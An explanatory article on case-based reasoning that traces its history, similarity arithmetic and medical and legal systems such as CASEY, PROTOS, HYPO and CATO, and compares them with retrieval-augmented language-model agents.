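# What case-based reasoning systems teach about AI decisions made from retrieved cases

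## How case-based reasoners and retrieval-augmented agents work

Case-based reasoning (CBR) is a method in artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing its solution. Researchers developed it from the early 1980s onward, largely as an alternative to rule-based expert systems, which reason by chaining general rules. A case-based program relies mainly on records of particular problems and how people handled them. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier, and who uses that earlier case to work out the diagnosis and treatment.

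Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now often work from retrieved material too. A hospital's assistant may look up passages in clinical guidelines before it answers, and a software agent may look up how it handled a similar task earlier. Both depend on finding something similar and working from it, which case-based reasoning (CBR) researchers studied for two decades.

### Cases and where the idea came from

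A case is a stored record of a past problem, its solution and, ideally, its outcome. Aha's *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application* writes it as a triplet of these parts. The case base, or case library, is the collection of cases a system can retrieve from, and the target problem is the new problem someone wants to solve. Watson's *How to Build a CBR System* uses a used-car pricing system as a teaching example. The problem part of each case lists the car's make, engine size, body type, age and colour, and the price the car sold for is both the solution and the outcome.

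Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem a system meets tend to recur (Leake, 1996, *CBR in Context*). Where both assumptions hold, the method has considerable practical advantages. Experts who dislike reducing their work to rules will often willingly describe their hardest cases. A user can fill a gap in the system's knowledge by adding a case, without calling in a specialist, and can inspect the precedent behind a recommendation.

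Case-based reasoning came out of research on human memory. Roger Schank, at Yale, argued that new situations remind people of earlier ones, and that these remindings guide understanding. In *Language and Memory* (1980), he proposed "memory organization packets", structures that both organize experiences and help to process new ones. His student Janet Kolodner built a program on this theory, CYRUS, which stored events in the lives of two US secretaries of state, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie. Her *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory* (1980) explains that CYRUS indexed each event by what distinguished it from others of its kind. For example, if nearly all diplomatic meetings are with foreign diplomats, a participant's occupation is worth indexing only when it is something else. When a user asked whether Vance's wife had ever met Mrs Begin, the program inferred that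 they would have met at a social political occasion, and found a state dinner in Israel in January 1980. Aamodt and Plaza count CYRUS as the first system that might be called a case-based reasoner, although it mostly answered questions about the past. *CHEF* (Hammond, 1986) applied the approach to planning. The program created cooking recipes from old ones and stored its failures as well as its successes, indexing the failures by the features that predicted them so that it could anticipate the same problems.

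### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza divided the work of a case-based program into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. The steps form a cycle because retaining a case adds it to the collection that the program searches next time.

Retrieval starts with an often incomplete description of the target problem and ends with a best-matching case. The program identifies the relevant features, sometimes inferring ones the user left out, then collects plausible candidates and compares them more closely. Some systems match on surface features alone, while others use general knowledge of the field. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, indexed its patient cases mainly by the internal states that explained the symptoms, and secondarily by the symptoms.

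Reuse can be plain copying, as when a classification program gives the target problem the retrieved case's label. Otherwise the program must adapt the retrieved solution to fit the target problem. In Watson's example, the target is a 2004 BMW with a two-litre engine, and the best match is a 2005 BMW with a three-litre engine that sold for $29,500. Since the target car is older and less powerful, the system lowers the estimate to $26,000. Aamodt and Plaza call this kind of adaptation transformational reuse. In derivational reuse, the case records the reasoning behind the old solution, including the subgoals, alternatives and dead ends, and the program replays that method under the new conditions.

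Revision tests the proposed solution and repairs it if it fails. The test usually takes place outside the program, when somebody applies the solution or an expert judges it. CHEF was an exception, since it ran its recipes through an internal simulation, generated a causal explanation of any failure, and changed the recipe accordingly. A medical treatment may take from a few hours to several months to show its result. Aamodt and Plaza allow the case into the case base in the meantime, but only if the system marks it as unevaluated. Aha splits this step in two, using "revise" for changing the solution and "review" for evaluating the result of trying it. The distinction matters because a program can change a solution fluently without anyone checking it.

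In the retention step, the program determines what to keep from the episode and how to index it. It may add a new case or broaden an old one to cover the new problem. It can also adjust its retrieval by giving more weight to features that led to a useful case and less to those that led to a useless one.

### Computing similarity

Retrieval needs a similarity measure, the rule that scores how alike a stored case and the target problem are. Most CBR systems, according to Watson, use the k-nearest-neighbour algorithm, which in its basic form scores every stored case against the target and returns the *k* highest. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, describe the common form of the score as a weighted average of feature-by-feature similarities:

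sim(T, S) = Σ wᵢ f(Tᵢ, Sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here T is the target problem, S is a stored case, wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and f is a local similarity between 0 and 1. For a numerical feature Watson uses

f(Tᵢ, Sᵢ) = (rangeᵢ − |Tᵢ − Sᵢ|) / rangeᵢ

so that identical values score 1 and values at opposite ends of the range score 0. Cunningham (2008), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Mechanisms for Case-Based Reasoning*, writes the measure as a weighted distance, d = Σ wᵢδᵢ. With δᵢ = 1 − f(Tᵢ, Sᵢ), the similarity equals 1 − d/Σwᵢ, and the nearest case is therefore also the most similar one.

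A lot depends on the weights. In an invented example, a maintenance program holds three records of water pump problems, and an engineer enters the readings from a fourth pump.

| | Bearing temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) | Hours since service | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80 | 6 | 2,000 | unknown |
| Case A | 80 | 2 | 2,500 | grease the bearing |
| Case B | 50 | 6 | 2,000 | realign the shaft |
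| Case C | 110 | 9 | 4,500 | replace the bearing |

Suppose the ranges are 100 °C, 10 mm/s and 5,000 hours. Case A matches the target exactly on temperature (1.0), differs by 4 out of 10 on vibration (0.6), and differs by 500 out of 5,000 on hours (0.9). With weights of 5 for temperature, 2 for vibration and 1 for hours, its score is (5 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 8, or 0.89. The last column below shows the scores when only the vibration weight changes, from 2 to 5.

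| | Temperature | Vibration | Hours | Score, vibration weight 2 | Score, vibration weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.89** | 0.81 |
| Case B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 | **0.86** |
| Case C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The program's advice changes from greasing the bearing to realigning the shaft, although the pump and the records are the same. The change occurs at a vibration weight of 3.5, where Cases A and B tie. In practice, an expert or a learning procedure may set the weights, and Watson warns students to expect trial and error. A high score also doesn't guarantee a usable solution. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that several researchers doubted that the most similar case is the easiest to adapt.

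### Where the knowledge sits

The pump program contains knowledge beyond its three records, because somebody chose its features and weights. *Structural Case-Based Reasoning and Ontology-Based Knowledge Management* (Bergmann and Schaaf, 2003) follows Michael Richter in naming four places where a case-based system stores knowledge. The vocabulary is the set of features and terms the system can use to describe a problem. The similarity measure encodes which differences matter, the adaptation rules encode how to change a solution, and the case base holds the individual experiences.

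A developer who puts more knowledge into one part of a case-based reasoner can put less into the others. Richter's *The Knowledge Contained in Similarity Measures* gives two extreme examples. A system whose case base contained every possible problem would need almost no knowledge anywhere else. The same would be true of a system whose similarity measure returned 1 when two problems belonged to the same class and 0 otherwise, but the developer would have to solve the classification problem before writing that measure.

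However, weights cannot make up for every gap in the vocabulary. Richter shows this with a logical example, which one can picture as a machine that runs only when its two switches are in the same position. The case base holds two records, one in which both switches were off and the machine ran, and one in which only the second switch was on and it failed. If both switches are now on, the new situation differs from the successful record in both switches but from the failed record only in the first, so no choice of non-negative weights can make the successful record the closer match. Adding a feature for whether the switches agree, and giving it enough weight, solves the problem.

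The four places also differ in how easy they are to update. Developers fix the vocabulary, the similarity measure and the adaptation rules before the system goes into use, and Richter considers changing them as hard as changing any other expert system. The system reads the case base only when it solves a problem, so people can update it by editing records. He therefore advises building as little knowledge as possible into the fixed parts.

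### Retrieval with language models

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learns, and these normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model retrieved text along with the question. The builder first splits a collection of documents into passages. A second model, the embedding model, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds their text to the prompt, the input from which the language model generates its answer.

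A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, q for the question and d for the passage:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' magnitudes, so two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

An older technique, which compares texts by the words they share, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Cunningham takes three short emails, one spam and two about a Graduate School Board meeting, drops filler words such as "the", and represents each email by which of the 14 remaining words it contains. The two board emails contain seven and eight of these words and share four, so their cosine is 4/√56, or 0.53. The spam email contains four and shares only "school" with the first board email, which gives a cosine of 0.19. This method misses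 synonyms because it counts only exact matches. Embedding models learn their numbers from large amounts of text and can place "car" close to "automobile", but those numbers are harder to interpret. In the pump example, an engineer can find the weight on vibration and change it, whereas an embedding generally has no single entry that stands for vibration.

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that consults retrieved documents or stored experience before acting. Software runs the model in a loop. The model generates an instruction, such as a search or a command, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. Agent memory is the store of the agent's past tasks, actions, outcomes and lessons. After each task, the software saves a record, often with a short lesson the model generated from the log. Before a new task, it retrieves the records whose embeddings are closest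 to the new task's. Such a record can be a case in Aha's full sense, but a passage from a manual usually isn't one because it doesn't describe a particular problem or an outcome. This is one reason to be careful when comparing these agents with case-based reasoners.

| Step | Case-based reasoner | Plain RAG | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | scores cases by weighted features | scores passages by closeness of embeddings | scores past tasks, and often documents, by closeness of embeddings |
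| Reuse | copies the solution or applies adaptation rules | the model generates an answer from the passages | the model generates actions from the records |
| Revise | someone tests the solution, then the system or a person repairs it | none | feedback from the task, where there is any |
| Retain | adds or changes a case | none | saves a record of the task |

Plain RAG therefore lacks the second half of the cycle. It generates an answer without requiring anyone to test it, and its collection grows only when people add documents. Some CBR systems were built this way too. Aamodt and Plaza describe help desks that retrieved cases only as information for the user to read. Leake calls the general type "retrieve and propose", in which the program found a case and a person adapted and evaluated it. Many successful applications worked this way, largely because writing adaptation rules required knowledge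 of the field, and developers had chosen CBR because they lacked that knowledge. In RAG, a language model does the adapting without anyone writing such rules, but there is no automatic replacement for the user's evaluation.

Richter's four places also have counterparts in retrieval-augmented agents. The document collection or the agent's memory replaces the case base, and the embedding model supplies the similarity measure and much of the vocabulary. The language model's parameters replace the adaptation rules, but they also contain much knowledge about the world, fixed at training, that may contradict the retrieved text.

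Builders of case-based systems in medicine, law and engineering repeatedly found that the most similar case could not be reused, that case libraries got worse as they grew, and that cases that were right when stored went out of date. RAG systems and agents share the retrieval step behind the first problem. Agents with memory also store their own results, as the older systems did, and any stored text can go out of date. But a language model is far more flexible than a set of adaptation rules, and might handle mistakes that would have made an older program fail. Which of the older systems' failures should we expect in the newer ones?

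## Medicine, 1980s to 2000s: treating patients from past cases

Medicine seemed well suited to case-based reasoning. Hospitals already kept patient records with roughly the structure that a case needs. Begum and colleagues (2011) point out in *Case Based Reasoning Systems in the Health Sciences* that the symptoms serve as the problem, and the diagnosis and treatment as the solution. The method also resembled what doctors do. According to Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, psychological research in the 1980s showed that a core part of diagnosis is a kind of pattern matching, in which doctors reason from their experience with earlier patients.

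General rules were harder to get than past cases. *Case-based reasoning: A review* (Watson and Marir, 1994) lists the usual complaints about expert systems: developers struggled to extract knowledge from experts, often spent years building a program, and then found it difficult to maintain. Medical rules also interacted, so anyone writing a rule had to anticipate how it would combine with all the others. Adding a patient record looked much easier than adding a rule, which could interfere with old ones in ways that were hard to trace.

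That argument is stronger in some parts of medicine than in others. According to *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval*, a field may suit the method if people value its records of solved problems and if experience is worth at least as much as textbook knowledge. Psychiatry was a plausible candidate. In the early 1980s Janet Kolodner, who had built CYRUS, studied in detail how a psychiatrist had reasoned about several of his difficult patients. This work led to SHRINK, a program that could recall an earlier patient and concentrate on the symptoms that had mattered for that patient's diagnosis. For example, a psychiatrist reminded of someone with somatization disorder (many physical complaints without an adequate physical cause) should consider whether the new patient has it too.

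SHRINK remained a research program. Kolodner reported in *Extracting Information from Experience*, a Georgia Tech progress report, that by January 1986 it could tell several mood disorders apart in some "easy" cases. She added that analogy to previous experience would be unreliable without feedback on how earlier decisions had turned out. In medicine that feedback can be slow, and it can be ambiguous because patients sometimes recover despite the wrong treatment.

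### CASEY: checking a precedent against a model of the heart

Doctors understand the mechanics of the heart much better than the causes of depression. Phyllis Koton, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used this knowledge of the heart in CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs. Her colleague William Long and others had already built the Heart Failure program, which reasoned from a causal model of the heart and blood vessels. The model linked diseases to internal states of the body, and those states to symptoms and test results. This reasoning was thorough but slow. *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning* (Koton, 1988) proposed using past patients' cases for familiar problems and keeping the full model for unfamiliar ones.

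CASEY produced a causal explanation in the form of a network linking the patient's findings to the internal states that would cause them. It stored this network with each patient, along with the diagnosis, the recommended therapy and any information about the outcome. A typical patient description had about 40 features. CASEY used all of them in retrieval, but gave more weight to those that had been evidence in the explanations of similar earlier patients. After each diagnosis, it raised the weights of the features used in the new explanation. CASEY therefore derived its weights from the causal model, one patient at a time, whereas somebody had to choose the weight on vibration in the water pump example.

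Koton illustrates the rest of the process with a new patient called Oprah, for whom CASEY retrieved a stored patient called Mary. They shared several findings, including a heart murmur and breathlessness on exertion, but they also differed in many ways. Some of the differences were:

| Feature | Mary (stored case) | Oprah (target problem) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 67 | 77 |
| Temperature (°F) | 98.7 | 98.6 |
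| Heart rate | 99 | 84 |
| Pulse | normal | slow to rise |
| Electrocardiogram | strain on the left ventricle | thickening of the left ventricle |
| Chest X-ray | general enlargement of the heart | enlargement of the left ventricle |

CASEY checked separately whether each of these differences affected Mary's causal explanation, whereas a conventional similarity measure would have combined them into a score. The difference in temperature was insignificant because both readings were normal. The difference in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, took more work to assess. Mary's explanation included a thickened left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and the evidence for it was a strain pattern that Oprah did not have.

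CASEY therefore searched the model for other evidence of a thickened left ventricle and found two pieces in Oprah's record, a different electrocardiogram pattern and the enlargement on her X-ray. The difference was now repairable, so CASEY copied Mary's explanation, kept the thickened ventricle, and replaced the strain pattern with Oprah's two findings. If any difference had been neither insignificant nor repairable, CASEY would have rejected the match and run the Heart Failure program from the beginning. It also did this if the user rejected its solution.

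CASEY checked whether Mary's explanation could apply to Oprah before transferring it. Koton wrote that a program without a causal model instead copies the best match's solution and "hopes for the best". She argued that CASEY's repaired solutions, unlike the recipes that CHEF tested in a simulation, needed no separate test because the causal model had already validated them.

That argument depends on the model being right, and Koton acknowledged that the model was incomplete. It did not use a patient's age or sex as evidence for any internal state, although both are related to heart disease, so the ten-year gap between Mary and Oprah could never invalidate the match. CASEY could partly compensate, because it looked for regularities across all the features of its stored patients and might learn an association with age that the model lacked. But the check still missed whatever the model left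 out. Koton considered the most serious limitation to be that the model could not represent two states jointly causing a third, so CASEY could not reason about such combinations either.

Koton used cases rather than converting the whole causal model into quick rules linking symptoms to diagnoses. Heart patients often have several diseases at once, she argued, and working out rules for every combination would take an impractical amount of computing. CASEY only had to learn the combinations that turned up in real patients.

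Koton (1988), in *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations*, compared CASEY with the Heart Failure program, which it was meant to speed up. When CASEY could adapt a stored explanation, it reached the same solution as the program with, on average, about a hundredth of the effort. This shows that CASEY's checks and repairs preserved what the program would have concluded. It is weaker evidence of medical accuracy, because if the program misdiagnosed a patient and CASEY made the same mistake, the comparison would count that as a success. The reduction in effort also depended on having a close match in the case base. The MIT group first tested CASEY with a case base of 40 patients, and later collected 240 cases for a larger test.

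### PROTOS: learning from an expert's corrections

Bruce Porter and Ray Bareiss, at the University of Texas, studied how to diagnose patients without a causal model to check against. They worked in clinical audiology, the diagnosis of hearing disorders. Porter, Bareiss and Holte argue in *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains* that most classification programs of the time relied on explicit generalizations and were largely ineffective where theory was weak or too complex to compute with. Their program, PROTOS, kept actual patients as examples of each disorder. These examples defined the category, even if no single set of features belonged to all of them.

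PROTOS had to decide which examples to look at first, and how to compare them with the new patient. Watson and Marir describe three kinds of links that it used for this:

- Some links ran from a feature, such as a test result, to the disorders or individual patients it suggested.
- Each disorder had links to its stored patients, with the most typical ones first.
- Other links connected patients who differed in only a few features, and recorded the differences.

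PROTOS used the new patient's features to identify likely disorders, then compared the patient with typical examples of each. If a near neighbour of the best candidate fitted better, PROTOS could follow the difference links to it.

PROTOS could also match features that were not identical, using a network of general knowledge to explain how they might play the same role. To take an everyday example, a program can match a chair on a pedestal with a chair on four legs if it has stored the fact that pedestals and legs both hold up a seat. The quality of a match depended on how good the explanation was as well as how many features the cases shared.

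Much of that knowledge came from a human expert, who accepted or rejected each match PROTOS proposed. After a rejection, the expert supplied the right category and explained the relevant features, and PROTOS adjusted its links so it would be less likely to repeat the mistake. If a new case closely resembled a stored one, PROTOS could merge the two or discard the new one, which kept the case base small.

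This spared the expert from stating general rules. But each correction also changed what PROTOS would treat as similar in future, so a teacher could pass mistaken or unusual views on to the program. PROTOS depended on the judgement of whoever trained it, whereas CASEY could check a match against a causal model.

The developers trained PROTOS on 200 patients in 24 categories from a speech and hearing clinic, and Watson and Marir report an "absolute accuracy" of 100% after training. This suggests that the expert's explanations contributed a good deal, since there were only about eight patients per category on average. But the figure is hard to interpret because Watson and Marir don't define absolute accuracy or say how many patients were used for testing. It also doesn't show how well PROTOS would have done at another clinic, where the patients and vocabulary might be different.

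### ICONS and CARE-PARTNER: from diagnosis to treatment

CASEY and PROTOS mainly explained or classified what was wrong with a patient. Recommending treatment adds a difficulty, because a treatment that suits one patient can harm another with the same disease.

ICONS, which Rainer Schmidt, Lothar Gierl and colleagues developed in Germany in the 1990s, advised on antibiotics for intensive-care patients with bacterial infections. A laboratory may need a day or more to identify the bacterium, and seriously ill patients often cannot wait that long, so doctors begin with drugs effective against the most likely bacteria. ICONS looked for an earlier patient with a similar infection and adapted the list of suitable antibiotics to the new patient's contraindications, such as allergies or poor kidney function.

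This adaptation is easier when the earlier patient had fewer restrictions than the new one. If the earlier patient could take any of four drugs and the new patient is allergic to one of them, the program can remove that drug. If the earlier patient had the allergy instead, the stored list has only three drugs, and the program cannot tell from the list that a fourth would now be suitable. A precedent with fewer restrictions than the new patient is therefore safer to reuse than one with more, even if the more restricted patient is more similar overall.

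Bacterial resistance created a different problem. The structure of the heart doesn't change from one patient to the next, but bacteria evolve, so a drug that worked for last year's patient may fail this year. The old case is still an accurate record, but its recommendation has gone out of date. ICONS therefore needed current laboratory findings on which drugs still worked, as well as past cases. Researchers later developed more general methods for handling outdated cases.

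Schmidt and Gierl's published tests compared ways of retrieving cases and of summarizing groups of cases as typical patients. Such tests can show that a program finds the right records efficiently, but showing that patients live longer or have fewer side effects would require following patients whose doctors used the program's advice.

CARE-PARTNER came from a cancer centre in Seattle, where Isabelle Bichindaritz worked with transplant physicians in the late 1990s. Patients need years of follow-up after a stem-cell transplant and can develop serious complications such as graft-versus-host disease, in which the transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. Doctors near the patients' homes usually provide this follow-up, but they may see few such patients. CARE-PARTNER was meant to give these doctors access to the centre's experience. It combined past cases with rules and established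 treatment pathways so that a recommendation would not rest only on a single unusual patient.

Clinicians rated CARE-PARTNER's recommendations for real clinical situations against their own standards of care and found most of them acceptable. This is closer to a safety test than CASEY's comparison with another program, because a specialist can recognize a dangerous recommendation that a causal model would miss. But an average rating might give an unnecessary blood test the same weight as a missed case of graft-versus-host disease, which could kill the patient.

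### Precedents as explanations, and use in practice

Showing doctors the past case behind a recommendation is useful only if it helps them judge the recommendation better.

The most similar past patient isn't necessarily the best one to show a doctor in support of a recommendation. Dónal Doyle, Pádraig Cunningham and the physician Paul Walsh studied this in a system that helps doctors decide whether to admit infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, or send them home. If the system recommends admission, an earlier infant who was slightly less ill than the new patient but was still admitted supports the recommendation better than one who was slightly more ill, even if both are equally similar to the new patient. In 2006 the three published an evaluation of how useful clinicians found such explanations.

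People generally respond well to cases as explanations, and extra information that helps them compare the past case with the current one adds some benefit. But a convincing precedent could also persuade a doctor to accept bad advice. To test this, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations in the experiment and measure how often doctors catch them with and without the precedent.

Few of the medical systems reached ordinary practice. Watson and Marir classed CASEY and PROTOS as academic demonstrators and found little evidence that anyone had used such programs in real situations. Case-based reasoning as a whole was doing better, and they cited Kolodner's count of more than 100 applications in use across all fields. Ten years later, *Case-based medical informatics* (2004) still described medical applications as limited and called for research to prove that the method could work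 in practice with electronic health records. It listed growing complexity and ethical issues among the obstacles.

Schmidt and Gierl put much of the blame on adaptation. A patient record has many features, and a difference in any of them might make an old treatment unsuitable for a new patient. CASEY could check such differences because Long's group had spent years building a model of the heart, but most areas of medicine had no comparable model. Many medical systems therefore stayed with "retrieve and propose" and left adaptation to the doctor.

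## Law, 1980s to 2000s: arguing from precedents

A past legal case, or precedent, can bind a judge, whereas a doctor who finds an earlier patient's case unhelpful can ignore it. In common-law countries such as the United States, courts generally have to follow the earlier decisions of higher courts in their jurisdiction when the cases are relevantly alike. The two sides in a lawsuit also search the same decisions for opposite purposes, so a program that returned only the most similar case would help at most one of them.

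In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, at the University of Massachusetts, built HYPO, a program that produced arguments for both sides and left the verdict to the user. In *Compare and Contrast* (1987), they call case-based reasoning "inherently adversarial" and add that there is seldom one right answer. They thought the approach suited law because legal rules are incomplete, rely on poorly defined terms and sometimes lead to inconsistent results.

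Legal similarity also has little to do with everyday similarity. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of decisions in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous but not visibly so. A program that compared physical descriptions would have missed the connection, so HYPO's builders had to describe cases by what mattered legally.

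### HYPO: comparing cases by their legal strengths

HYPO covered US trade secret law, which protects valuable business information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who obtained the information by improper means, such as bribery, or who used it knowing it was confidential. Defendants often reply that they could have obtained the information legitimately.

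The program described each case by its dimensions, which are aspects that can strengthen or weaken one side's position. A dimension had prerequisites (the facts needed for it to apply), a focal slot (the fact that could vary) and a range (which side a change in that fact would help). In the dimension for disclosed secrets, the focal slot was the number of outsiders who had learned the secret, and a higher number weakened the case of the plaintiff, the party suing. The similarity formula in the water pump example ignores direction, so it gives the same score to a reading 10 degrees above the target and one 10 degrees below.

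HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. The dimension for security measures had eight levels, but *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) counts ten of the 13 dimensions as yes-or-no matters.

Ashley and Rissland demonstrate HYPO on a real dispute. Crown Industries developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused a competitor, Kawneer, of using its trade secrets. HYPO first checked which dimensions applied. The "disclosed secrets" dimension applied because Crown had already sold the packs to five shops. The "restricted disclosure" dimension was a "near miss", meaning that only some of its prerequisites held. This dimension would have helped Crown if the people who learned the secrets had agreed to keep them.

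HYPO then ordered the stored cases by the dimensions they shared with the new one. It ranked one case as more "on point" than another only if it shared every dimension that the other case shared with the new one, plus at least one more. In another of HYPO's disputes, one precedent shared three dimensions with the new case and a second shared two, but the program left them unranked because the first precedent's three dimensions did not include both of the second's. This ordering needs no weights, unlike the score in the pump example. Each unranked precedent could support a separate argument.

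The program's arguments had three parts. First, for Kawneer, HYPO cited *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost. Second, for Crown, it distinguished that precedent, which means pointing out a relevant difference as a reason not to follow it. The plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, and Crown had told only five. HYPO also cited a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the plaintiff had told 6,000 outsiders and still won. Third, for Kawneer, it distinguished *Data General* because those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's customers had not.

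HYPO could also suggest hypothetical changes to the facts. If Crown's customers had agreed to confidentiality, *Data General* would share both disclosure dimensions with the new case and become more on point than *Midland-Ross*. Crown would then have by far the stronger argument. Crown's lawyer could learn from this which missing fact was worth looking for.

The court in the real dispute ruled against Crown and relied on *Midland-Ross*, the same precedent HYPO had selected for Kawneer. The match is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Ashley and Rissland had picked it as an illustration.

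### CATO: teaching students which differences matter

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases. CATO replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. CATO had 26 factors, 13 for each side, and 148 cases.

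One of its exercises concerned a tavern owner, Tony Mason, who invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade and told the recipe to a sales agent for the Jack Daniel's distillery. The company then marketed the same kind of drink without paying him. *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) compares his case with *Boeing v. Sierracin*, which the plaintiff won. The last column below shows which differences the distillery's lawyer could use to distinguish *Boeing*.

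| Factor | Favours | Lemonade | *Boeing* | Use to the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in negotiations | defendant | yes | yes | none (shared) |
| Security measures | plaintiff | yes | yes | none (shared) |
| Defendant knew information was confidential | plaintiff | yes | yes | none (shared) |
| Information could be reverse-engineered | defendant | yes | no | **distinction** |
| Defendant agreed not to disclose | plaintiff | no | yes | **distinction** |
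| Disclosures to outsiders were restricted | plaintiff | no | yes | **distinction** |
| Defendant used restricted materials | plaintiff | no | yes | **distinction** |
| Unique product | plaintiff | yes | no | none (helps plaintiff) |
| Identical products | plaintiff | yes | no | none (helps plaintiff) |
| Secrets disclosed to outsiders | defendant | no | yes | none (helps plaintiff) |

The cases differ on seven factors. Four of the differences help the defendant, and the other three make Mason's case stronger than Boeing's. A student arguing for the defendant would help Mason by saying that *Boeing* was different because the distillery's product was identical to Mason's. An ordinary similarity measure has a comparable flaw because it lowers the score for all seven differences, including the three that strengthen Mason's case.

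Even a genuine distinction may be unimportant. CATO judged this with a factor hierarchy, which linked each factor to the broader legal questions it affected. For example, an agreement not to disclose and security measures are both evidence that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. The distillery's lawyer can emphasise the missing agreement by arguing that Mason failed to protect his recipe. Mason's lawyer can downplay it by pointing to his security measures, which also show an effort to protect the recipe. A factor can also cancel one that favours the other side. The recipe is less valuable because people could work it out from the drink, but Mason's was the only tavern selling the drink, which suggests that the recipe was valuable after all.

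Aleven and Ashley (1997), in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, tested CATO for three weeks in a first-year legal writing course. Students who used it improved their basic argument skills about as much as students taught in small groups by a highly experienced instructor, but were less prepared to write a legal memo. CATO had the same weakness. A grader who didn't know the source of its answers marked them among the best in the class on the skills test but below average on the memo. Comparing two cases well is only part of writing a legal analysis, and Aleven, in *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, concluded that teaching should include the full complexity of that task from the start.

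Desai and Ashley later tried a version in which students argued in a simulated courtroom. Students who used it did better than those who used the original on only one of six test questions, though that question asked them to apply their skills to an unfamiliar area, copyright law. The result is also uncertain because only 15 of the 22 students in the courtroom group and 7 of the 23 in the other provided usable data. The students who persisted with each version may have differed in ability or motivation.

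Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus also tested how well such programs could predict verdicts, which neither HYPO nor CATO was designed to do. In the results Bench-Capon reports, a version of HYPO predicted 127 cases correctly and 9 incorrectly, and made no prediction in 50. Brüninghaus and Ashley's own program, IBP, which grouped CATO's factors by legal issue, predicted 170 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and made no prediction in one. When it gave an answer, this version of HYPO was right slightly more often than IBP (93% against 92%), but it answered far less often.

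### When a precedent forces a decision

HYPO and CATO generated arguments without determining when a court had to follow a precedent. The philosopher John Horty later drew on their work to state a formal rule. A precedent forces a decision for one side if the new case is at least as strong for that side as the precedent was. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, expresses this in terms of factors. If side *s* won precedent P, then P forces a decision for *s* in new case N when

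Pₛ ⊆ Nₛ and N₋ₛ ⊆ P₋ₛ

Here Pₛ is the set of factors in P that favour *s*, P₋ₛ is the set of those that favour the other side, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every factor that helped the side that won the precedent, and no factor against that side that the precedent lacked. Any remaining differences can only strengthen that side's position.

Consider an invented dispute in which a battery manufacturer sues a former business partner, and suppose that *Boeing* is the only precedent.

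| | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Effect of *Boeing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boeing* (plaintiff won) | agreed not to disclose; security measures; restricted disclosures; restricted materials used; knew information was confidential | disclosure in negotiations; secrets disclosed to outsiders | – |
| Battery case | the same five, plus identical products | the same two | court must find for the plaintiff |
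| Battery case with one added factor | the same six | the same two, plus information could be reverse-engineered | court is free to decide either way |

In the second row, the identical products only strengthen the plaintiff's case, so the defendant cannot use them to distinguish *Boeing*. In the third row, the defendant can point out that the *Boeing* court never had to weigh reverse engineering. The plaintiff may still win, but *Boeing* is no longer enough to decide the case, even though the two cases share seven factors.

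If the court now finds for the defendant, its decision becomes a precedent too. Suppose a later case has the same factors except that the products are not identical. That case is weaker for the plaintiff than the one just decided, so the court must find for the defendant again. *Boeing* still governs cases without the reverse-engineering factor.

Horty also developed a stricter account, in which a precedent's force depends on the reason the court relied on. If the Boeing court had held that the agreement not to disclose alone outweighed the two disclosure factors, *Boeing* would also govern cases with the agreement but without the plaintiff's other four factors. A later court would still be free to decide differently in a case involving reverse engineering, because that was not among the factors that the Boeing court outweighed. The difficulty is determining which reason a court relied on.

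Precedents leave many cases undecided under either account. With 13 factors for each side, there are 8,192 possible sets of factors per side and about 67 million ways to pair them. One precedent can settle many of these pairings, but Bench-Capon thinks settling all of them would probably take more cases than courts have ever decided.

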